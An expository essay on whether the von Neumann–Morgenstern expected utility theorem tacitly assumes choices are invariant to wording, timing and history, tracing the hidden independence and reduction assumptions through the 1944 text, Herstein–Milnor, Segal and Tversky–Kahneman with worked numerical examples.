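# Does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assume more consistency than its axioms state?

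## What the theorem says, and the question it leaves

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or should choose, among options whose results are uncertain. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. Roughly, if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, then every outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put the idea forward in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They discussed it mainly in words in the first edition and, as they explain in the preface to the second, then added an appendix deriving it from axioms.

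Economists and philosophers often cite the theorem as a reason to think that a sensible agent maximises expected utility. But the theorem starts from a single fixed ranking of gambles, and actual agents may choose differently depending on how their options are worded, when they choose, and what has happened beforehand. Does applying the theorem to such an agent assume a kind of consistency that none of the theorem's four conditions requires?

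### Lotteries and the ranking of them

An outcome is a final result, described as fully as the agent cares about. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability one. A lottery can also have other lotteries as prizes, which makes it a compound lottery.

*The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, gives a numerical example. Lottery L pays 0, 1 or 2, and lottery M pays 2 or 3. A fair coin decides which one the agent plays.

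| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lottery M | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between L and M | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last row comes from averaging the chances in L and M. The chance of ending with 2, for instance, is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6, which is 0.4. Treating the coin toss as equal to the one-stage lottery in that row is called reduction. The row is written ½L + ½M. In general, pL + (1 − p)M means playing L with probability p and M otherwise.

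A preference relation is a single ranking of all the lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written L ∼ M. The novelty is that the ranking covers lotteries and not just outcomes. Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed maximising expected utility in the eighteenth century, started with how much people value outcomes and used that to evaluate lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead took the ranking of lotteries as given and derived the value of outcomes from it.

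### The four axioms

For all lotteries L, M and N:

1. Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.
4. Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, where an agent might reasonably have no ranking at all. Transitivity rules out circular rankings.

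Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. Many people balk at this because they would refuse any gamble between dying and gaining ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, despite the small chance of being killed.

Under the independence axiom, an agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. Suppose the prizes are holidays and an agent prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. Then it also prefers a lottery with a 30% chance of Bangkok and a 70% chance of Cardiff to one with a 30% chance of Amsterdam and a 70% chance of Cardiff. The chance of Cardiff is the same in both lotteries, so it doesn't affect the preference.

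The "if and only if" in the independence axiom matters. Many presentations, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, state only one direction, from L ≽ M to the ranking of the mixtures, which is slightly too weak. For example, an agent ranking lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam might be equally happy with every lottery that gives some chance of Cardiff, and prefer all of those to Amsterdam for certain. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies continuity and one-way independence. But no utility function fits it, because a 90% chance of Cardiff would need a higher expected utility than a 10% chance, and the agent ranks the two equally. The two-way axiom excludes this ranking. Mixing each city half and half with Cardiff gives Cardiff for certain in one case and a 50% chance of Cardiff in the other. The agent ranks these equally, so the reverse direction would require it to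 rank Cardiff and Amsterdam equally too, but it prefers Cardiff.

The computer scientists Parsert and Kaliszyk state the two-way version in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026), where they wrote out the theorem and its proof for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Textbooks now state the theorem in a similar way, but von Neumann and Morgenstern did not. The list of axioms most people learn derives from N. E. Jensen's 1967 paper, and according to the HET Website, the 1944 axioms included no explicit independence axiom.

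### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over it. A preference relation ≽ on those lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a real number u(x), such that for any two lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of x in lottery L, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. The two sums are the expected utilities.

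One direction of the theorem is easy to prove: if an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences satisfy the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are numbers, and "at least as great as" is complete and transitive on numbers. Continuity holds because a weighted average of a high and a low number can equal any number in between. Independence holds because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive p and then adding the same amount to each preserves the inequality.

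The other direction is more surprising. If an agent's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms, it is exactly the ranking an expected-utility maximiser would produce, even if the agent has never heard of utility. The theorem implies nothing about how the agent arrives at its ranking, and the agent need not calculate anything.

The function u is unique up to scale and zero point. If u fits a ranking, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function fits. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They differ in where they put zero and in the size of a degree, but a temperature gap that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Because each agent's scale is arbitrary, the bare numbers can't be compared between agents.

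### Building utility out of gambles

The proof shows how to construct u. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an agent choosing between three holidays prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0, so u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. The utility of Bangkok is the chance of Cardiff at which the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

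There cannot be two such chances, because Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Suppose one gamble gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and another a 37.5% chance, and both otherwise give Amsterdam. The two gambles share a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. In the remaining 2.5%, the first gives Cardiff and the second gives Amsterdam. Since the agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, Independence implies that the agent prefers the first gamble.

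Once Bangkok has a number, any two lotteries over the three cities can be compared. Suppose the first is a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and the second is a 40% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam, so independence allows that gamble to replace Bangkok in the coin toss. Reduction then turns the resulting compound lottery into a ½ × ¾ = 37.5% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam. The agent prefers the second lottery because its chance of Cardiff is higher. The expected utilities give the same order, with ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = 0.375 for the toss and 0.4 for the second lottery. On another permissible scale, with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, they are 2.5 and 2.6, in the same order.

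The general proof repeats this for any finite list of outcomes. Each outcome gets the probability at which it matches a gamble between the best and the worst. Every lottery then boils down to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. (An agent indifferent between the best and the worst is indifferent among everything, and a constant u will do.)

### Where does the ranking come from?

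Each of the four axioms, such as completeness or transitivity, is a condition on a preference relation. The axioms apply to a relation that is already given, and they don't guarantee that a particular agent has one. Parsert and Kaliszyk's formal statement includes a set of outcomes and a relation R on the lotteries over it, but no variable for the date or for how the options are worded.

We can observe or build a decision procedure, which is whatever maps a set of options, as described at a given time and after a given history, to a choice. We write it as C(X; d, t, h), where X is the menu of lotteries on offer, d the description, t the time and h the history. The value of C is the set of lotteries on the menu that the procedure may choose, usually one, sometimes several in a tie. The notation adapts that of the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, who wanted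 a way for policy-makers to respect people's choices even when those choices conflict. They write C(X, d) and let d cover every "ancillary condition", meaning any feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but isn't relevant to a planner's evaluation of the options. Their examples include the time of choice and the labelling of one option as the status quo.

The consistency hypothesis is then the claim that there is one preference relation ≽ such that, for every menu X and every d, t and h,

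C(X; d, t, h) = the lotteries L in X with L ≽ M for every M in X.

The description, the time and the history appear on the left of the equation but not on the right. So the hypothesis requires choices from different menus to fit a single ranking when these conditions are fixed, and it requires that ranking to stay the same when they change.

The part about menus has an exact test. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, consider a rule that picks one item from every non-empty menu drawn from a finite set. The rule always picks the top available item in a single ranking if and only if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. It requires that when the item chosen from a large menu is still available in a smaller one, the rule picks it there too. The part about conditions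 can be checked by holding the menu fixed and varying everything else. Bernheim and Rangel call it a choice reversal when the same menu yields different choices under two ancillary conditions.

The two parts are more closely connected than they look. Rubinstein and Salant describe a chooser who takes a from the menu {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. If the same three items are offered in two steps, first asking whether the chooser wants c and, if not, whether it wants a or b, it ends up with b instead of a. Rubinstein and Salant argue that, for a robot that takes in a description of a problem and outputs a choice, having a single ranking just means that the choice doesn't depend on the procedure used to reach it.

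A procedure can reverse its choice when a gamble is reworded and still satisfy all four axioms within each wording. Suppose it values the three holidays as before when the wording gives the chance of getting Cardiff, so that Bangkok has utility 3/4, but puts Bangkok at 1/2 when the wording gives the chance of getting stuck with Amsterdam. It is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Under the Cardiff wording it takes Bangkok, since 0.75 beats 0.6. Under the Amsterdam wording it takes the gamble, since 0.6 beats 0.5. The theorem applies to each wording separately and yields two utility functions. No change of scale or zero point turns one into the other, because Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on one scale and halfway on the other.

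Whether the choices violate an axiom depends on how we pool them. If we record each as a strict preference, the record contains both "Bangkok ≻ gamble" and "gamble ≻ Bangkok". By definition, no strict preference relation can contain both, so there is no relation for the axioms to be true or false of, and the behaviour falls outside the theorem. If we record them as weak preferences, Bangkok comes out indifferent to the gamble. By the same reasoning, it also comes out indifferent to both a 55% chance of Cardiff and a 70% chance, but the procedure prefers 70% to 55% under either wording, which violates transitivity.

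Some sensitivity to presentation is compatible with the hypothesis. Under the rule that Herbert Simon called satisficing, a person goes down a list and stops at the first item that is good enough, so reordering the list may change the choice. But Rubinstein and Salant show that the items the rule would choose under some ordering fit a single ranking with just two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the order of the list only breaks ties. This is why C has to allow ties. The allowance can be abused, because a procedure that always takes the first item on the list would count as indifferent among all lotteries, and the constant utility function that represents this indifference predicts nothing.

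Time also affects whether two options count as the same. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, two options, x and y, both pay off on a certain date. A person choosing on that date takes x, but the same person choosing one period earlier takes y. This is a reversal if "the same option" means the same payoff on the same calendar date. If we instead measure delays from the moment of choice, the menus differ, because one involves a longer wait. We could also write the time of choice into every option, so that no option ever appears twice and no reversal can occur, but Bernheim and Rangel object that each choice would then give no guidance about any other.

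What the hypothesis requires of an agent also depends on what a preference is. Some economists take preferences to be just a summary of choices. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, completeness is automatic if the agent must always choose something. But no single preference can summarise choices that vary with the wording. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. A person might then have one steady ranking and still choose against it when the wording is confusing, so the theorem could apply to the ranking even though the hypothesis fails for the behaviour. Choices can also be consistent without matching the person's judgments. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who, through some fault, always picks what makes them least happy, so that their choices fit a single ranking that is the reverse of the one in their head.

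There are three broad answers to what the consistency hypothesis adds. It may only limit the theorem's domain, as "a finite set of outcomes" does, so that the theorem doesn't apply to an agent who fails it. It may be a substantive demand on agents that needs its own evidence or argument. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, treat the irrelevance of ancillary conditions as a basic premise that behavioural economics challenges with many examples of reversals. Or the hypothesis may be part of what "preference" means. In that case, a leaning that reverses when the options are reworded is not a preference, and anyone who grants that an agent has preferences over lotteries has already granted the hypothesis.

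## Finding the assumption in the original text and in the proof

The four axioms contain nothing about how options are described or when the choice is made. But von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with both in section 3 of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where they explain what they mean by utility. They handled time by narrowing the theory's scope, and partly handled description with two axioms that modern lists leave out.

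### Putting every event at one moment

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a person who has a clear preference between any two imagined events, or between an event and a gamble over other events. In subsection 3.3.3 they point out that these events lie in the future, and that comparing events in different future periods would be a needless complication. They therefore place all events "at one and the same, standardized, moment, preferably in the immediate future". They add in a footnote that preferences across periods have interesting but still obscure connections with the theory of saving and interest.

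This passage is relevant to the time half of the consistency hypothesis, but it doesn't stipulate time invariance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern only fix the date of the outcomes. If every outcome arrives just after the choice, there is only one possible delay, so an agent that would change its mind as a payoff draws nearer never gets the chance. This hides one kind of inconsistency, but an agent could still rank immediate gambles one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday. Each day's ranking could satisfy every axiom, and standardising the moment of the outcomes gives no reason to expect the two rankings to match.

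The word "reproducible" comes closer to filling the gap. In a footnote to 3.3.2, von Neumann and Morgenstern remark that it ought to be possible to find out a person's preferences reproducibly, just by asking. In 3.5.1 they write that they can proceed once the reader concedes that preference and the mixing of events exist and that people can observe both reproducibly. They also use reproducibility as a test. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had noticed that if a person can compare differences in utility, utility has a numerical scale. They set his suggestion aside because they doubted that reproducible observations could establish such comparisons. Asking again means asking later, and probably in slightly different words, so a reader who grants reproducibility has granted something very near the whole consistency hypothesis. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ask for this concession before they state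 their axioms and don't list it among them.

### Two axioms about description

The 1944 axioms come in three groups. Group A makes the ranking complete and transitive, and group B relates it to the mixing of events. Group C, the "algebra of combining", consists of two equations. In the notation used so far for probabilities, with u and v for the things the agent ranks, they are:

- 3:C:a: pu + (1 − p)v = (1 − p)v + pu
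- 3:C:b: p(qu + (1 − q)v) + (1 − p)v = pq·u + (1 − pq)·v

Under 3:C:a, the order in which a gamble's parts are described makes no difference. This is a narrow form of description invariance, but it can still be violated. The earlier agent put Bangkok at 3/4 when the wording gave the chance of Cardiff and at 1/2 when it gave the chance of Amsterdam. That agent violates 3:C:a if the two wordings differ only in which city comes first.

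Under axiom 3:C:b, the reduction axiom, a wheel with a 25% chance of leading to a second wheel, which gives an 80% chance of a prize, counts as a single wheel with a 20% chance of that prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern note, correctly, that the axiom's formula is the right arithmetic for two successive mixings. The axiom also assumes that the agent values the two arrangements equally, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern seem to have felt some unease about this, because they comment that the postulate may have "a deeper significance" and refer the reader to 3.7.1.

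Von Neumann and Morgenstern have already put all events at one moment, so the two-step gamble differs from the one-step gamble only in layout. Axiom 3:C:b therefore belongs to the half of the hypothesis about description. If the wheels turned a year apart, an agent might also care about waiting for the news, and the axiom would then be a requirement about time as well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take a probability to be a long-run frequency, which fits this reading because two wheels in sequence pay out as often as the equivalent single wheel.

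Neither equation covers the case where one outcome has two names. The letters u and v stand for how good the events are to the agent, and the notation has no symbol for how someone describes those events.

### A "specific utility of gambling"

In 3.7.1 von Neumann and Morgenstern ask whether they have proved too much, since people may like or dislike the mere act of taking a chance, and expected utility may exclude this feeling. They reply that their axioms are not meant to exclude it. The axiom that comes closest to excluding it is 3:C:b, which they find plausible unless economists adopt a much more refined psychology than the one available. Yet they conclude that a "specific utility of gambling" cannot be formulated without contradiction "on this level". In a footnote they admit that this may sound paradoxical, but add that anyone who has seriously tried to axiomatise the idea will probably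 agree.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern don't write out the contradiction, but a simple version goes as follows. Suppose that every spin of a wheel adds a fixed amount g to the value of a gamble. The two-wheel gamble then gains 2g and the equivalent one-wheel gamble gains g. By 3:C:b the two have the same value, so 2g = g, and g must be zero.

The other natural version adds g once to anything uncertain, however many wheels it involves. This version satisfies 3:C:b but violates 3:B:b, which places u above any mixture of u with something worse. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0, and g is 0.01. A 99.5% chance of the best outcome, otherwise the worst, is then worth 0.995 + 0.01 = 1.005, so the agent would rather gamble than simply have the best outcome. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* connects the 1944 remark with this kind of choice, which economists call a violation of stochastic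 dominance. The agent takes one gamble although another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings, and a better chance of reaching some. According to the paper, hardly anyone built models of a utility of gambling because economists usually regarded stochastic dominance as a minimum requirement of rationality.

So "on this level" is the most important phrase in that sentence. A taste for gambling contradicts the axioms, but nothing in 3.7.1 suggests that it contradicts itself. In the version with a bonus per spin, the agent cares how many stages a gamble has, which 3:C:b already rules out. The passage therefore concerns the description half again and adds no new stipulation.

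### How the equals sign hid the independence axiom

Expected utility follows from the 1944 axioms even though independence isn't among them. The reason is axiom 3:A:a, under which exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds for any u and v. Indifference has no separate sign. If an agent is indifferent between two different lotteries, those lotteries have to fall under u = v, so u and v can't be lotteries.

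Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, pieced together the history from published papers, unpublished ones, letters and conversations with some of the people involved. As they explain, each u is best understood as an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that the agent ranks level with a given one. Write [L] for the class containing L. The 1944 axioms mix classes, so that p[L] + (1 − p)[N] should be the class containing pL + (1 − p)N. This makes sense only if the answer is the same whichever member of [L] we pick. In other words, it needs the following:

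if L ∼ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ pM + (1 − p)N.

That is the independence axiom for indifference, and it is equivalent to the versions for preference, given a complete ranking and suitable continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need to list it, because one can replace equals with equals in any equation.

For example, suppose an agent counts each unit of disappointment twice. Offered a chance p of winning x, otherwise nothing, the agent finds a sure amount v exactly as good when the possible gain of x − v balances the possible loss of v, which counts double. This gives p(x − v) = 2(1 − p)v, so the agent values the gamble at v = x·p/(2 − p). The same balance determines a value for any lottery over money.

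This agent values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 4,000 × 0.8/1.2, or about 2,667, so that gamble and a sure 2,667 belong to the same class. Mixing each with a 75% chance of nothing turns the sure amount into a 25% chance of 2,667, which the agent values at about 381, and the gamble into a 20% chance of 4,000, which it values at about 444. A 25% chance of that class therefore has two different values, so mixing classes is not well defined.

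But only the use of classes rules this agent out. If we read u and v as single lotteries, and the equals sign between them as indifference, the agent satisfies all the 1944 axioms. It ranks every lottery by a number, so it satisfies groups A and C. Group B requires, among other things, that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery rank between them. It does, because once v is fixed, both sides of the balance are averages over the outcomes, and a mixture averages them again.

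According to Fishburn and Wakker, Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage claimed in 1948 that the in-between conditions of group B were enough for expected utility. The economist Paul Samuelson convinced Savage by letter in 1950 that they were not. Savage in turn persuaded Samuelson that independence was a sensible demand, at first with an argument about making book against people who violate it. After "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", Samuelson found a reason he liked better, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the matching right shoe, but a lottery gives only one of its prizes, so the prizes can't complement each other in that way.

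Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, may have been the first to notice the unstated assumption. In a little-noticed 1949 paper, he wrote that treating utilities as indifference classes strictly requires a further axiom, which he stated. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each published the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Edmond Malinvaud's 1952 note was the first published work to explain how the original axioms contained it. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits the axiom to Marschak and, independently, to Samuelson, but according to Fishburn and Wakker, Samuelson said Marschak was the first to point it out to him.

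Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their third edition, in 1953, that their discussion of "natural operations" already covered what mattered in the axiom. They meant operations like putting two objects together on a scale, which corresponds to adding their masses. Fishburn and Wakker think the comparison fails. Adding masses makes sense because swapping an object for another of equal mass never changes the total, and experiments have confirmed this. The corresponding claim for lotteries is that swapping one for another that the agent likes equally never changes the value of a mixture, and much of the evidence is against it. They call the mathematics of 1944 correct but the choice of starting point unfortunate, since people face lotteries, not classes of them.

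The equals sign also makes 3:C:b a claim about preferences, which an agent could violate, because equality between indifference classes means that the agent is indifferent. Modern textbooks define lotteries as lists of probabilities, so both sides of 3:C:b are the same list and the axiom is trivially true. The 1944 version states reduction explicitly and leaves independence implicit, whereas textbooks state independence as an axiom and build reduction into the definition of a lottery.

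### Mixture sets

The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor gave the most economical version of the theorem in 1953. They start from a set of unspecified objects and a way of mixing them that obeys three equations:

1. 1x + 0y = x
2. px + (1 − p)y = (1 − p)y + px
3. p(qx + (1 − q)y) + (1 − p)y = pq·x + (1 − pq)·y

A set with such an operation is a mixture set. *A note on mixture sets in decision theory* (Mongin, 2001) presents mixture sets as the abstract counterpart of sets of lotteries, and functions that preserve mixtures as the counterpart of expected utility. The second and third equations are von Neumann and Morgenstern's group C. Equality now holds between the objects themselves, before any preference is introduced.

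Preferences then have to satisfy only three axioms. First, the ranking is complete and transitive. Second, it is continuous: the probabilities at which a mixture of x and y is at least as good as z form a set that includes its end points, and so do the probabilities at which the mixture is at most as good as z. Third, independence holds for even mixtures: if x ∼ y, then ½x + ½z ∼ ½y + ½z. Even mixtures are enough because repeated halving extends independence to quarters, eighths and so on, and continuity extends it to all other probabilities.

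The third equation holds for some objects. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing to finding the centre of gravity of two weights, and for points in space the equation is elementary geometry. It also holds for lists of probabilities. But suppose the objects are actual arrangements of wheels and tickets, and px + (1 − p)y means "spin a wheel that gives a ticket for x with probability p and a ticket for y otherwise". The left side of the third equation then has two wheels and the right side has one, so the equation is false and the arrangements do not form a mixture set. To apply the theorem, we would first have to treat all arrangements that give the same final chances as the same object. An agent that cares about the number of wheels violates none of Herstein and Milnor's axioms for preference, because their framework cannot describe such an agent.

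The assumption becomes visible when the theory starts from events instead of probabilities, as Savage's does. In his theory, a gamble assigns a payoff to each possible state of the world, such as each face of a die. His sure-thing principle is that a choice between two gambles should ignore the states in which they pay the same. Someone who counts money won on an even roll as worth double satisfies this principle, because equal payoffs on any face cancel. But they prefer 10 on an even roll to 10 on an odd roll, although both are a 50% chance of 10. So the sure-thing principle alone doesn't imply expected utility over lotteries.

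Fishburn and Wakker add the missing assumption and number it. It says that the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that generate the same lottery. With a fair die, this means that swapping the payoffs on any two faces leaves a gamble's value unchanged. The agent must therefore value money in the same way on every face, and expected utility follows, given the usual continuity condition. Under Fishburn and Wakker's assumption, the sure-thing principle and the independence axiom are equivalent.

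### The line of the proof that uses reduction

The textbook proof on the HET Website collapses compound lotteries in its definition of a lottery, rather than listing reduction among its axioms. It then relies on this step several times, most importantly in the argument that utility takes the form of an average.

Let B be a good lottery and W a bad one. For any lottery L ranked between them, f(L) is the one chance of B, otherwise W, that the agent finds exactly as good as L. The argument then goes:

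1. By definition, L ∼ f(L)B + (1 − f(L))W, and likewise for M.
2. Replace L and M in a mixture by these equivalents. By independence, used twice, pL + (1 − p)M ∼ p[f(L)B + (1 − f(L))W] + (1 − p)[f(M)B + (1 − f(M))W].
3. Collect the terms: pL + (1 − p)M ∼ [p·f(L) + (1 − p)·f(M)]B + [the remaining probability]W.
4. Only one chance of B matches any lottery, so f(pL + (1 − p)M) = p·f(L) + (1 − p)·f(M).

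The last line is expected utility. The third line is reduction, and its only justification on the page is "Rearranging a bit". That is enough if lotteries are just lists of probabilities. But for someone facing real wheels, line 2 describes a two-stage gamble and line 3 a one-stage gamble, and the proof works only if the agent is indifferent between them. In the holiday example, the same step turned a coin toss for a 3/4 chance of Cardiff into a 37.5% chance of Cardiff. The proof also uses this step earlier, to show that a larger chance of the better lottery is always better and that a matching chance exists.

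We can work through these lines with numbers for the agent that counts disappointment double. Let B be 4,000 for sure and W be nothing. A 6/7 chance of 4,000 is worth exactly 3,000 to this agent, so f(3,000) = 6/7. A 25% chance of 3,000, otherwise nothing, is worth 429.

Suppose first that the agent values a two-stage gamble from the end, replacing the second stage with the sure amount it is worth and then valuing the first stage. Line 2 gives a 25% chance of reaching a second stage that has a 6/7 chance of paying 4,000. The second stage is worth 3,000, so the whole gamble is worth 429, as it should be. Line 3 multiplies the chances to give a single-stage 3/14 chance of 4,000, which is worth 4,000 × 3/25, or 480. The proof breaks at the rearrangement from line 2 to line 3 because it changes the gamble's value.

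Suppose instead that the agent always multiplies out the probabilities before valuing a gamble. It already treats line 2 as a 3/14 chance of 4,000, so its valuation rises from 429 to 480 in that line, and the rearrangement doesn't change that value. Independence is therefore the step that fails for this agent. The formula for one-stage gambles and the size of the discrepancy are the same in both cases.

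### Does independence imply reduction?

Writers often say that the independence axiom implies reduction. The usual argument starts from the assumption that L ∼ qM + (1 − q)N. By independence, pL + (1 − p)K ∼ p[qM + (1 − q)N] + (1 − p)K. Expanding the brackets turns the right side into a one-stage lottery over M, N and K with probabilities pq, p(1 − q) and 1 − p.

But expanding the brackets is reduction, so the argument is circular. Whether this matters depends on what the agent is ranking. If the objects are lists of probabilities, the bracketed and expanded forms are the same list, and reduction only requires that a lottery be as good as itself, which completeness already guarantees. Independence is not needed, and the agent that multiplies out first satisfies reduction while violating independence. If the objects are compound lotteries, the two forms are different options, and indifference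 between them is a separate condition.

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, makes the separation precise. He studies two-stage lotteries, whose prizes are tickets for ordinary one-stage lotteries. Besides reduction, he considers compound independence, which requires that swapping one ticket for a better one, with everything else unchanged, gives a better two-stage lottery. Segal also calls this the certainty equivalent mechanism, because an agent can satisfy it by replacing every ticket with the sure amount it is worth.

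Together with continuity, compound independence and reduction imply expected utility. Suppose the agent prefers L to M. By compound independence, the agent prefers a gamble that gives a ticket for L with probability p and a ticket for N otherwise to the same gamble with M in place of L. By reduction, the agent ranks the one-stage lotteries pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N in the same order, as the ordinary independence axiom requires.

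Segal also shows that each condition alone is compatible with every ranking of one-stage lotteries. We can extend any such ranking to two-stage lotteries in a way that satisfies reduction by multiplying out each two-stage lottery and ranking the result. We can instead satisfy compound independence by replacing each ticket with its sure equivalent and ranking the resulting one-stage lottery. So the textbook independence axiom includes a requirement about swapping tickets and relies on another about layout.

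The agent that counts disappointment double has to give up one of the two. Suppose it chooses between 3,000 and 4,000, and in the two-stage version it has a 25% chance of getting past the first stage.

| Layout | The 3,000 option | The 4,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 25% chance: 429 | 20% chance: 444 |
| 25% gate, then the prize, valued stage by stage | sure 3,000 after the gate: 429 | 80% chance after the gate: 381 |

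The final probabilities in the two rows are identical, since 25% of 80% is 20%. The agent takes the 4,000 option when the choice has one stage, and the 3,000 option when it works stage by stage. It commits before the gate in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from a change of mind.

The reversal occurs because, under this formula, splitting a risk into two stages lowers its value unless one of the stages is certain. A chance p followed by a chance q multiplies the prize by pq/[(2 − p)(2 − q)] when the agent works stage by stage, and by pq/(2 − pq) in a single stage. The first denominator is larger by 2(1 − p)(1 − q). The sure 3,000 loses no value because it has no second risk. The order of the stages makes no difference, so an 80% chance followed by a 25% chance of 4,000 is also worth 381.

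This is a negative utility of gambling of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought impossible to formulate on their level. The agent has one complete and transitive ranking of two-stage lotteries, which satisfies compound independence and violates only reduction. If we record only final probabilities, the agent ranks one pair of lotteries in two opposite ways, and the consistency hypothesis fails.

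Economists have good reason to study agents like this. Segal takes the evidence on how people choose to favour compound independence over reduction, and *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* reports an experiment in which people violated reduction. In *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) give conditions under which a Nash equilibrium still exists among players who may violate reduction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.

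## Checking whether a procedure depends on description or timing

An agent is sensitive to layout if it values a two-stage gamble differently from the one-stage gamble with the same chances. To test a decision procedure for this and related sensitivities, we keep the menu X fixed in C(X; d, t, h) and change one other thing at a time: the wording, what the agent has already worked out, the date of choice, or the date on which the agent learns the result.

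### Rewording the options

Logicians call a rule extensional if it treats the same things alike whatever anyone calls them. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, Arrow (1981) applied the term to choices that depend on the set of available options and not on how anyone describes that set. His example is a shopper whose income doubles along with every price. The shopper can afford the same baskets of goods as before, so economists confidently predict the same purchases, although every number in the description has changed. Arrow calls extensionality an element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it".

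The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the same requirement invariance. They rank four substantive assumptions behind expected utility by their appeal as rules of rational choice. Cancellation, their name for the idea behind the independence axiom, has the least appeal, and many theorists have challenged it. Transitivity and dominance come next, where dominance forbids choosing an option that is worse in some cases and better in none. They rank invariance highest because everybody accepts it.

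Theorists also seldom write this condition down. According to Tversky and Kahneman, it is so basic that theorists assume it tacitly when they define the options. A theory that defines an option as a list of payoffs and probabilities cannot distinguish two wordings of the same list. Arrow is an exception, since he calls the shopper's indifference to doubled numbers an axiom.

When experiments turned up violations of cancellation, many theorists built alternatives to expected utility that dropped it, and some dropped transitivity as well. Tversky and Kahneman point out that most of these models still assume invariance, as expected utility does. So if an agent's choices depend on how its options are described, most of these models can't describe those choices either.

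The two definitions differ over what makes descriptions equivalent. Arrow treats two descriptions as equivalent if the available options are the same. Tversky and Kahneman treat them as equivalent if the agent would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of the same problem. The choice should then be the same even if the agent never reflects. Suppose a shop charges 98 in cash and 100 by card. A customer pays by card when the sign mentions a cash discount, but in cash when it mentions a card surcharge. This violates Arrow's extensionality, but it violates Tversky and Kahneman's version only if the customer would agree, on reflection, that the two signs announce the same prices.

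Asking an agent the same question twice can distort the test, because the first question changes the agent's history. A person, for example, may remember the first answer and repeat it to look consistent. We can avoid this with a computer program by restoring its original state before asking again in other words. With people, researchers can give each wording to a different group. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study that presented medical treatments by survival rates to some respondents and by death rates to others.

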